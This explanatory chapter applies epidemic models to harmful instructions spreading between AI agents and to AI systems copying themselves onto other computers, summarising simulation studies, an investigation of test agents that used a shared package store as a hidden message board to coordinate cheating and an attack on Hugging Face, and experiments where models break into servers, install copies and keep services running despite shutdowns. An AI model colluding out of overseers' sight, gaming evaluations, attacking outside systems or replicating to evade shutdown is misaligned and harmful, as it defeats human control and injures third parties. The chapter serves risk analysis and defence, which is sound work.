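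Software variety also limits the harm to people outside the pool of vulnerable hosts. The customers who lost most from NotPetya had few alternatives to the suppliers it disrupted. If all the suppliers in an industry run the same vulnerable software, one worm can stop them all at once, leaving their customers with no other supplier.

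## Do harmful instructions that spread between AI agents run out of agents to infect?

Harmful instructions can run out of agents to infect, but the shortage may not last. In simulations, they have infected nearly every agent in a population within a few dozen rounds of conversation. But each infection is usually limited to one session of a running agent, and people start new sessions all the time. When agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, nearly all those already in contact with each other joined in, and new batches kept arriving.

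### Sessions as hosts

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks. The program gives the model a text containing instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the agent has opened. The model then writes more text, which may be a reply or a command to do something like send a message or edit a file. If it is a command, the program carries it out, adds the result to the text and runs the model again.

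Anything in that text can affect what the agent does next. The model cannot reliably distinguish its owner's instructions from instructions in a web page or another agent's message. If one agent writes a harmful instruction in a message or a shared file, another agent that reads it may follow it. If the second agent also passes it on, the instruction has become a replicator.

Thousands of agents can run the same language model at once, and an infection changes only the text that one of them is working from. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a study by a research lab at the Chinese company Tencent, therefore treats each session, rather than the model, as a host. The same model can be infected in one session and clean in another, and a session can become susceptible again after somebody resets it.

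Ending an agent's session ends the infection, unless the agent has saved the instruction somewhere it will read later, such as a configuration file. In that case the stored configuration is the host, and restarting the agent doesn't clear it.

Ordinary use keeps adding uninfected sessions. Suppose a company runs 1,000 sessions at a time and each lasts an hour on average, so 24,000 new sessions start each day. If R0 is 2, an outbreak levels off with half the running sessions infected, as in the SIS model. About 500 sessions are then newly infected every hour, or 12,000 a day, which is twelve times the number running at any moment. In the SIS model, recovered hosts can be infected again. Here new sessions take their place, so the outbreak can continue without infecting any session twice.

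### The first simulations

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated populations of up to a million agents that could read images as well as text. Each agent kept an album of recent images. In every round the agents paired up at random, and one in each pair showed the other an image and asked a question about it. A harmful image could pass only from the agent that asked to the agent that answered.

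Let β (beta) be the chance that an infected agent passes the image on when it asks a clean agent a question, and γ the chance that an infected agent recovers in a given round. The infected share, *c*, then changes at the rate

d*c*/d*t* = (β/2) × *c*(1 − *c*) − γ*c*

This is the SIS equation with *K* equal to β/2. *K* is half of β because an infected agent asks the question in only half of its rounds. R0 is β/(2γ), so the infected share settles at 1 − 2γ/β if β is greater than 2γ, and otherwise falls to zero.

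Agents in the simulation recovered when the harmful image dropped out of their albums, but they could then receive it again. An album normally held ten images, and each new image pushed out the oldest. When Gu and colleagues cut the album to two images, the harmful output spread more slowly. After 16 rounds, between 44 and 56 per cent of agents were producing it, compared with 78 to 90 per cent with ten images. But the outbreak still reached 90 per cent of the agents by about round 24.

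In the largest simulation, nearly all of the million agents were infected after 27 to 31 rounds. Gu and colleagues started it with 1,024 infected agents instead of one to save computing time. By their formula, starting with one would have added about 14 rounds if every possible transmission succeeded and no agent recovered.

The agents ran LLaVA-1.5, a small model from 2023, and the result depended on a specially prepared image. Harmful instructions in plain text infected no agents in the same simulation. Some weaker versions of the image kept spreading from agent to agent, but the agents carrying them mostly did not produce the harmful output, or stopped producing it, so counting carriers would have overstated the harm.

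Text did spread in *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024), which simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs, with one agent infected at the start. In one setting, the number of infected agents followed a logistic curve until all were infected, which took about five turns in a town of 10 and about 11 in a town of 50. Lee and Tiwari interpret this as more efficient spread in larger populations. But any logistic outbreak takes less time per agent in a larger population, so the result doesn't show that agents in large towns are easier to infect.

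In another setting, the instruction barely spread and died out after about three turns, because agents dropped it faster than they passed it on. Each agent recalled only the three memories that its memory system scored highest, and in this setting the instruction scored too low to keep being recalled. By the definitions used for diseases, the first outbreak saturated its pool, while the second ended with nearly all of its pool still susceptible.

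Lee and Tiwari also tested defences in short chains of agents. One defence, which marked text from other agents, stopped every attack at first, but 76 per cent of attempts succeeded after they adapted the attack. An agent that resists one version of an instruction may therefore be susceptible to the next, much as people who had recovered from Covid-19 in Manaus were partly susceptible to the Gamma variant. When the marking was combined with a label naming the agent that wrote each message, it stopped every attempt.

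### A projection for 40,000 agents

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, estimate how far a harmful instruction could spread among the roughly 40,000 active copies of OpenClaw, a program people use to run their own agents. They measured how often the instruction infected an agent in an isolated test network with far fewer agents, then used the SIS model to calculate how far it would spread among all 40,000 copies.

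In the projection, each agent is in contact with *m* others per cycle of interaction, and each contact with a clean agent infects it with probability *p*. One infected agent therefore becomes 1 + *mp* infected agents after the first cycle. If owners clean a share *q* of the infected agents per cycle, each infected agent has a chance of 1 − *q* of staying infected. Taking logarithms turns these changes per cycle into continuous rates:

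*K* = ln(1 + *mp*)

γ = −ln(1 − *q*)

The infected share then settles at 1 − γ/*K*, which is the SIS result, 1 − 1/R0.

If an infected agent makes five contacts per cycle and *p* is 0.63, the average success rate across the five language models that Zhang and colleagues tested, one infected agent becomes 4.15 in the first cycle. *K* is then ln 4.15, or 1.42. If owners clean 5 per cent of infected agents per cycle, γ is 0.051, and the infected share settles at 1 − 0.051/1.42, or about 96 per cent, which is 38,600 agents. Each cycle after that, owners clean about 1,900 agents and the instruction reinfects about as many.

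The choice of language model makes little difference at this rate of cleaning. The steady level is 95 per cent for the most resistant of the five models and 97 per cent for the least. If owners clean half of the infected agents per cycle, the steady level falls to between 37 and 58 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that frequent cleaning alone can't prevent large-scale infection. In their formula, though, the infection dies out if cleaning is fast enough that γ is greater than *K*. When *p* is 0.63, that means cleaning more than 76 per cent of infected agents per cycle. With only one contact per cycle, cleaning half of them is enough.

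The result depends heavily on the assumption that a cleaned agent is immediately susceptible again. Zou and colleagues rejected that assumption for Code Red because cleaned computers were probably immune. If the owners in the projection still clean 5 per cent of infected agents per cycle, but also protect each cleaned agent permanently, the instruction still infects nearly all 40,000 agents once. The number infected then halves about every 14 cycles. After 100 cycles, about 350 agents are infected, compared with 38,600 if cleaning gives no protection.

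Cleaning an agent removes the instruction, but the model will respond to another copy just as it did to the first. In this respect, cleaning is more like restarting a camera infected with Mirai than like patching a web server. The owner has to change something else to protect the agent, and Zhang and colleagues recommend isolating agents so that an instruction can't make lasting changes to their configuration. Some owners would probably do this after an infection and others wouldn't, so the real outcome would fall between the two calculations.

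The projection also assumes all the agents are equally exposed and mix evenly. If agents kept talking to the same few others, they would soon be sending the instruction mostly to agents that already had it, which would slow the spread.

### How readily agents adopt each other's mistakes

The chance that an exposed agent adopts what it reads is the hardest number to estimate in these models. Two experiments from 2026 measured this chance with more recent language models.

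Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, tested how a false claim, not a harmful instruction, spread among six copies of the model grok-4.3. They linked each agent to two, four or all five of the others and gave one agent the false claim. On average, a third of the agents directly exposed to the claim adopted it, regardless of how many links each agent had. More links still led to more adopters, because more agents saw the claim.

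Niu and colleagues let the claim continue to spread in 12 of their 36 tasks. It reached 20 per cent of the other agents when each agent had two links and 33 per cent when each had four or five. In the fully linked group, 33 per cent is no more than the first round of contact would produce, so the new adopters seem to have persuaded hardly anyone else. Agents that had rejected the claim once may have kept rejecting it. It's also possible that copies of one model tend to respond alike, so that some claims persuaded most of the group and others nobody. The averages don't show which explanation is right.

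In the same paper's mathematical model, agents that have rejected a claim are immune to it only while they can still see the reason for rejecting it. When they lose that reason, for example because it is no longer in the text they are working from, they become susceptible again.

Wu and colleagues also assume that recovery gives no lasting immunity. They separate the chance that an agent starts a harmful action by itself from the chance that it continues one another agent started. To measure the second, they wrote 20 scenarios in which an agent could take a prohibited action, such as making an unauthorised refund. A version of the Qwen model with weakened safeguards began the harmful work, and the tested agent received the unfinished work with an instruction to continue. For comparison, they also gave each agent a normal task and a direct request for the same harmful action.

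| Model | Harm in normal tasks | Harm after a direct request | Harm after receiving unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| glm-5.3-flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| glm-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

The highest figure, 95 per cent, comes from the same weakened version of Qwen that had produced the unsafe work. The other three models range from 40 to 85 per cent. Each model attempted each scenario only once per condition, so the figures are rough. Wu and colleagues calculate that a model that took no harmful actions in 20 normal tasks could still take them in almost 14 per cent of such tasks over the long run.

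Even a very low rate of spontaneous harm may be enough to start an outbreak in a large population. If one session in 10,000 goes wrong by itself, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one of 30,000 sessions will. Whether the harm then spreads depends on how many other sessions receive that session's work and what share of them adopt it. In the simplest version of the model by Wu and colleagues, R0 is the product of the two. R0 is therefore above 1 if each infected session passes its work to more than 2.5 others when the adoption rate is 40 per cent, or to more than about 1.05 when it is 95 per cent.

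The experiment doesn't show that such an outbreak would happen, and Wu and colleagues state that they have not demonstrated a chain of infections. They tested a single handover and counted harmful actions, but didn't measure whether the agent then passed the unsafe work on. An explicit instruction to continue is also a stronger push than a message an agent happens to read.

In a separate test, the researchers found that agents may be able to reach each other when their operators think they can't. Under the default settings of one widely available testing tool, two supposedly separate environments could exchange information over a shared network. Another tool gave each environment its own network, and the same exchange failed. An operator who assumes that every session is isolated may therefore underestimate how many agents could be infected.

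### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Some of them discovered that they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages, and used it as a message board. Many then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to find out how the test was scored. Investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the events from the agents' messages and records of their reasoning.

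The first message appeared on the evening of 8 July. More than 50 agents were using the board within a few hours, and about 1,200 had used it by the end of 13 July. The attack began early on 11 July and involved about 700 agents. A plan spread as agents shared results, asked for help and assigned each other work, although nobody had planted a self-copying instruction.

The share that joined depends on which agents we count.

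| Group | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|
| All agents launched in the tests (tens of thousands) | Under 4% |
| Agents that used the board (about 1,200) | About 58% |
| Agents on the board at least four hours before the attack (533) | Over 90% |

The share of agents that would join if they had the chance is probably higher than 58 per cent, because some of the 1,200 may have stopped running before the attack began. The 533 agents in the last row were present when the plan appeared, and few stayed out. METR adds that some may have taken part only briefly.

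Even if all 533 had joined, at least 167 of the 700 attackers must have come from outside that group. OpenAI had launched more sets of agents on 10 and 11 July, and METR found that the agents from these sets that reached the board during the attack joined very quickly. Uninvolved agents on the board were running out, but OpenAI's testing supplied new ones.

We can't infer from the figure of over 90 per cent how susceptible AI agents are in general. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran the same internal research model, which METR describes as highly persistent. The agents that found the board were also not a random sample of those in the tests. They had usually received a task that an error in the test made impossible, and were already looking for ways to cheat, so they had a reason to join a plan that offered help with cheating. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained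 to collaborate in some situations, which could also have made them more willing to join.

The figure also does not show how much of the participation was due to contagion. Agents with the same model, kind of task and obstacle might have come up with similar plans independently. The speed of the change suggests that messages mattered a great deal, since hundreds of agents switched to the attack once one agent had posted a method that another had confirmed. But METR did not run a comparison group of agents without access to the board, and it relied on AI agents, which made errors, for much of its analysis.

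Most of the tens of thousands of agents that never used the board probably never saw the plan, so we can't conclude that they were resistant to it. They may have been as susceptible as the 533, or much less so if their tasks were possible and they had no reason to cheat.

The attack faded because its participants stopped running. A large fraction of the agents' runs ended at about the same time early on 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators METR identified. METR doesn't know why. The attack had also produced little that helped the agents deceive the scoring system, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

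The messages outlasted the agents that wrote them. During the tests, resets returned some agents' memory to an earlier state but left the board untouched, so an agent that had forgotten the plan could read it again. A new agent could read it too. To remove the infection completely, OpenAI would have had to clear the board as well as end the sessions.

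## What would limit an AI system that copies itself onto other computers?

Today the main limit is probably the number of computers powerful enough to run the system that it can break into or rent. In tests, AI systems have broken into machines that researchers prepared for them and installed working copies of themselves. None of these tests involved well-defended computers on the open internet. The supply of hosts is less fixed than it was for Code Red or Slammer, because a capable system could find new ways into computers, pay for them or run on cheaper ones.

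### What counts as a copy

To copy itself, an AI agent has to copy both its software and its language model, which consists mainly of *weights*, the billions of numbers that training produces. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) defines self-replication as an AI system creating, without human help, a separate, running copy of itself with the same functions on a device it can access.

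A copy is separate only if it keeps working when the original stops. Many AI products fail this test because they send every request to the developer's servers. Someone could install such a product on a thousand computers, and every installation would stop working when the developer switched the servers off. For this reason, Pan and colleagues mainly tested models whose weights anyone can download.

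A harmful instruction passed between agents can be a few lines of text, and it relies on a model that is already running. A self-copying AI system has to bring its model along or download it. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), the largest model that copied itself had about 119 gigabytes of weights and ran on two H100s, which are powerful *GPUs* (graphics processing units, the chips that run most large models). An ordinary office computer couldn't run that model, even if it were easy to break into.

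### From all servers to possible hosts

The system has to be able to reach a host over a network and gain access to it, either by exploiting a weakness or by renting it. The host also needs enough memory and computing power to run the model.

The following estimate is for a smaller model that needs only one high-end GPU. All the figures are assumptions, chosen to show how the conditions combine.

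| Machines | Assumption | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Servers with a suitable GPU | 2 million worldwide | 2,000,000 |
| Those reachable from the internet | 5% | 100,000 |
| Those with a weakness the system can exploit | 2% | 2,000 |

If all three assumptions were too high by a factor of three, the pool would be about 74 machines. If they were all too low by the same factor, it would be 54,000, which is still less than a sixth of the number of addresses Code Red infected.

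The system can enter a machine and still fail to copy itself there. In the tests by Air and colleagues, the model Qwen3.6-27B gained full control of its target in 28 runs and produced a working copy in 16 of them. At that rate, the system would copy itself onto about 1,100 of the 2,000 machines on the first attempt.

Machines this scarce would also be hard to find by trying addresses at random. With 2,000 suitable machines, about one internet address in 2.1 million leads to one. A copy that scanned six addresses a second, as Code Red did, would take about four days on average to find a host. At Slammer's rate, it would take nine minutes. The real search would be slower, because checking whether a machine has both a suitable GPU and a usable weakness would take longer than a single scan.

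Once the system had infected one computer in an organisation, it could reach some of the organisation's other machines that are not accessible from the internet. Rented machines are a separate supply of hosts, available to anyone who can pay and pass the provider's checks.

### Copying with access already granted

Pan and colleagues gave 32 AI systems access to a second machine in a test environment and asked each system ten times to copy itself there. Eleven of the 32 succeeded at least once. The success rate rose from 10 per cent for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70 per cent for one with 123 billion. The smallest models that succeeded can run on a personal computer. Some systems also succeeded when the second machine lacked software, disk space or full network access. Because the researchers had provided access to the second machine, the experiment tested only the last part of the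 process, installing the copy.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 model variants in a *cluster*, a group of computers managed as one. Each agent had to keep its service available while an automatic process kept shutting down copies of it. Eighteen variants started at least one new copy, but only seven ever set up a separate service that the shutdowns did not reach. The best of them, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did this in 70 per cent of attempts. Qwen-2.5-72B often added copies to the original service, where the process removed them.

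These agents could already start services in the cluster, so this test didn't involve breaking in either. The models dated from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and newer ones might do better.

RepliBench, a set of 20 tests from the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, covers more of the process. It includes simplified versions of tasks such as passing identity checks for financial services and buying computing power. The latest published results, in the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, cover 11 of the 20 tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves on new machines and keeping their access.

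The AI Security Institute judged that models were unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions, where they would have to complete many steps in a row without being noticed. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* points out that even a perfect score in testing wouldn't prove that a model could replicate itself, or that it would try to.

### Breaking in first

Air and colleagues gave an agent the address of a vulnerable server and told it to break in and install a working copy of a model there. Their success rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task.

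| Model doing the work | Model it installed | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% |

The GPT and Claude models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead. By Pan and colleagues' definition, only the Qwen models replicated themselves. The 81 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 is therefore more useful as a guide to what downloadable models may achieve once they are as capable.

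Refusals made a large difference to the success rates of some models. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs. It succeeded in 19 per cent of the remaining runs, or 7 per cent of all runs. Refusals would be weak protection against a deliberate attacker, because rewording the request could get around them, and anyone who has a model's weights can train them away.

In another test, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself along a chain of rented machines from Canada to the United States, Finland and India. Each new copy attacked the next machine, and the three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. The researchers ended the test while the last copy was still working.

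In the chain, copies made further copies, but an outbreak also requires each copy to make more than one on average. A model that succeeds in a third of its attempts therefore has to attack more than three suitable machines before somebody shuts it down. Each copy in the chain had only one target, and the researchers had told it where to look.

The targets were also much easier to break into than most real servers. Each had a single simple weakness and none of the usual defences, such as software that detects intruders. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is likely to be finding GPU servers that a model can reach and break into, a step they didn't test.

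### A worm that borrows computing power

An AI system could get around the shortage of powerful machines if most of its copies used a model running on another computer. For *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm that installs a language model on any infected machine with a suitable GPU. Copies on weaker machines, including small internet-connected devices, send their questions to one of those models.

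Guan and colleagues released the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines and let it run for a week each time. On average it took control of 23 machines and copied itself to 20. In some runs it passed through seven generations of copies. The researchers had given the machines weaknesses common in company networks, so we can't infer from these runs what share of a well-maintained network the worm would infect.

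For a worm like this, a susceptible host no longer needs a GPU. In the estimate above, the pool would include ordinary servers and office computers as well as the 2,000 GPU machines. But the copies on weak machines don't meet Pan and colleagues' requirement that copies be separate, because they can't plan attacks without querying a model on another machine. Once the infected GPU machines were working at full capacity, more weak hosts would add little to the worm's speed, just as extra copies of Slammer added little once a network link was full.

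Defenders could therefore concentrate on the GPU machines. Guan and colleagues argue that no single machine is essential to the worm, since any infected GPU machine can run the model. But that protects the worm only if it has infected several GPU machines, so a network with only one or two would be easier to clear.

### Can the pool grow during an outbreak?

Code Red could exploit one flaw, so its pool could only shrink as owners patched, apart from new vulnerable computers that people switched on. An AI agent can try different weaknesses on different machines. Suppose each weakness is present on a share *f* of reachable machines, independently of the others, and the agent can exploit *n* of them. The share of machines open to it is then

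1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If *f* is 2 per cent, one weakness exposes 2 per cent of machines, ten together expose 18 per cent and fifty expose 64 per cent. Of the 100,000 reachable GPU servers assumed above, that would be 2,000, 18,000 and 64,000. Patching one weakness also achieves less when the AI can use others. If every owner fixed one of the ten, the pool would shrink only from about 18,300 machines to 16,600.

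Real weaknesses are not independent. A neglected server tends to have several and a well-run one may have none, so the pool would grow more slowly than the formula suggests. But the number of usable weaknesses can increase during an outbreak. The worm that Guan and colleagues built used published warnings to exploit three flaws that became public only after its language model had been trained. A warning meant to help owners patch their computers could therefore also enlarge the worm's pool until they did.

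Models are getting better at hacking. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate by its researchers that the length of hacking tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two newer models then did substantially better than that trend. Defenders can shrink the pool of vulnerable computers if they use the same skill first, and Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their own worm to find and patch weaknesses.

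The hardware needed to run a model that can copy itself can also fall. Air and colleagues tested two successive Qwen models with 35 billion parameters, each running on a single A100, an older high-end GPU. The earlier model never produced a working copy, while its successor did in 13 per cent of runs. Both are small enough that the best consumer graphics cards might be able to run them. If models of that size become good at breaking into computers, some home computers would join the pool of susceptible hosts without any change to the computers themselves.

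### Renting hosts instead of stealing them

In 2024 METR analysed a threat it called "rogue replication". According to Air and colleagues, METR treated AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) draws on METR's work to list what such an agent would have to do: earn money, obtain computers, install and maintain copies, and adapt when something goes wrong. For such an agent, money could matter more than the number of vulnerable machines.

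Air and colleagues put the rent for one A100 at $1 to $2 an hour. At $1.50, a copy costs $1,080 a month, so $10,000 of stolen money would keep nine copies running for about a month. To last longer, the copies would have to earn their rent through crime or ordinary work.

If copies spend everything they earn on renting machines for the next month, their number is multiplied each month by the ratio of earnings to rent. At a rent of $1,080 per copy, the number doubles if each copy earns $2,160 and halves if each earns $540. This ratio works like the effective reproduction number, and it too would probably fall as the copies multiplied, because they would compete for the same customers or victims. The population would stop growing when one more copy could no longer earn its rent, even if plenty of machines were still for rent.

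In September 2025, Grey and Segerie thought the main remaining obstacles were passing identity checks, making installations last, and getting past realistic security. They compared METR's finding that GPT-5 could complete software tasks of about 2 hours and 17 minutes half the time with an estimate that autonomous replication requires tasks that take weeks. The chain of copies in 2026 took less than an hour per step, so making one copy on an easy target doesn't require weeks of work, though finding income and staying ahead of defenders for months might.

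Grey and Segerie also argue that replication would create evolutionary pressure, because copies that were better at earning money or avoiding detection would outcompete the rest. This requires copies to differ and to pass on their differences. Copies with the same model weights could still carry different instructions or notes, or replace their model with another. Even if copies were identical, those on neglected machines would last longest, so the ones left after a clean-up would be the hardest to find.

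AI companies have given autonomous replication less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic once treated the capability as a trigger for stronger safeguards but had dropped it as a trigger by 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up releases.

In its tests up to 2025, the AI Security Institute had not seen a system try to spread without being told to. Pan and colleagues reported cases where a system copied itself without an explicit instruction, but they had designed the scenario so that the system would discover a plan to shut it down. A person who wanted to release a self-copying system would only need to tell it to spread, as the researchers did in most of these experiments.

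### Scarce hardware and attentive owners

There are good reasons to think an outbreak of this kind would stay small. The most capable models need far more hardware than the ones in these experiments. Liu and colleagues list Kimi-K2, a downloadable model, at a trillion parameters. If its weights took up as much space per parameter as Qwen3.5-122B's, they would total nearly a terabyte, and storing them would take at least 13 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At the prices Air and colleagues give, the hardware for one copy would cost about $30 to $50 an hour, or $280,000 to $460,000 a year. Compressing the weights would lower the cost but might make the model less capable.

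A copy is also easy to notice. Moving 119 gigabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 16 minutes at full speed, and the model then occupies an expensive chip that the owner probably wants to use. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual GPU activity, new model-serving programs and network scanning as signs owners could look for. They add that the first three are routine at organisations that work with AI, which are also the most likely to own suitable machines.

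Owners have to react faster when each copy makes another more quickly. R0 is the average time a copy survives divided by the average time it takes to make a new one.

| Time to make one new copy | R0 if owners remove copies after 1 day | R0 if owners remove copies after 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 8 | 80 |
| 1 day | 1 | 10 |
| 5 days | 0.2 | 2 |

If a copy always had a new target at hand, and its attempts took an hour each and worked one time in three, it would succeed roughly every three hours. The five-day figure is closer to what a slow random search for 2,000 machines would allow. The ten-day figure is based on the median time organisations take to detect an intrusion, which Air and colleagues cite from the security company Mandiant. Owners might notice a model using their GPU sooner than they would notice a typical intruder, but a copy that ran only at night could go unnoticed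 for longer.

Scarce hosts and alert owners reinforce each other as limits on the system's spread. When suitable machines are hard to find, owners have days to react instead of hours. If the system learns to find hosts faster, a response that was once quick enough will be too slow.

Removing the AI system from a machine protects that machine only if the system can't get back in. Patching one vulnerability is enough to keep out an ordinary worm, but an AI system that can exploit several may return through another. Its spread would therefore be closer to the SIS model, in which recovered hosts can be reinfected, than to the SIR model, in which they become immune.

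A provider of rented machines can close an account and stop every copy running on it, an advantage that owners of hacked machines lack. Copies would be harder to remove if they were spread over many accounts, providers and hacked machines. Air and colleagues stress that no single action would shut them all down.

### Why the number of copies can mislead

The damage from an outbreak depends on the harm per host as well as the number of hosts, and for AI systems that harm could vary enormously. A copy can act only while its model is running. A thousand copies that each get one minute of GPU time a day do about 17 hours of work in total, less than one copy that runs all day.

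Some copies in the experiments achieved little. In the cluster tests by Liu and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash started more than three new copies in 80 per cent of its runs but set up a lasting separate service in only 20 per cent. In Guan and colleagues' worm, a copy on a small device extended the worm's reach but couldn't plan an attack by itself, so counting it as equal to a copy on a GPU server would overstate what the worm could do.

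A few copies on powerful machines could be more dangerous than many idle ones, especially if those machines also gave access to money, confidential data or industrial equipment. Useful measures of such an outbreak would include how much computing power the copies control, how many can work independently and what they can access.

Shutting down every running copy might not end the outbreak, because idle copies can remain on disk. A stored copy uses no GPU time and attracts little attention, but it can begin to spread if a person or program restarts it on a suitable machine, even a month later.
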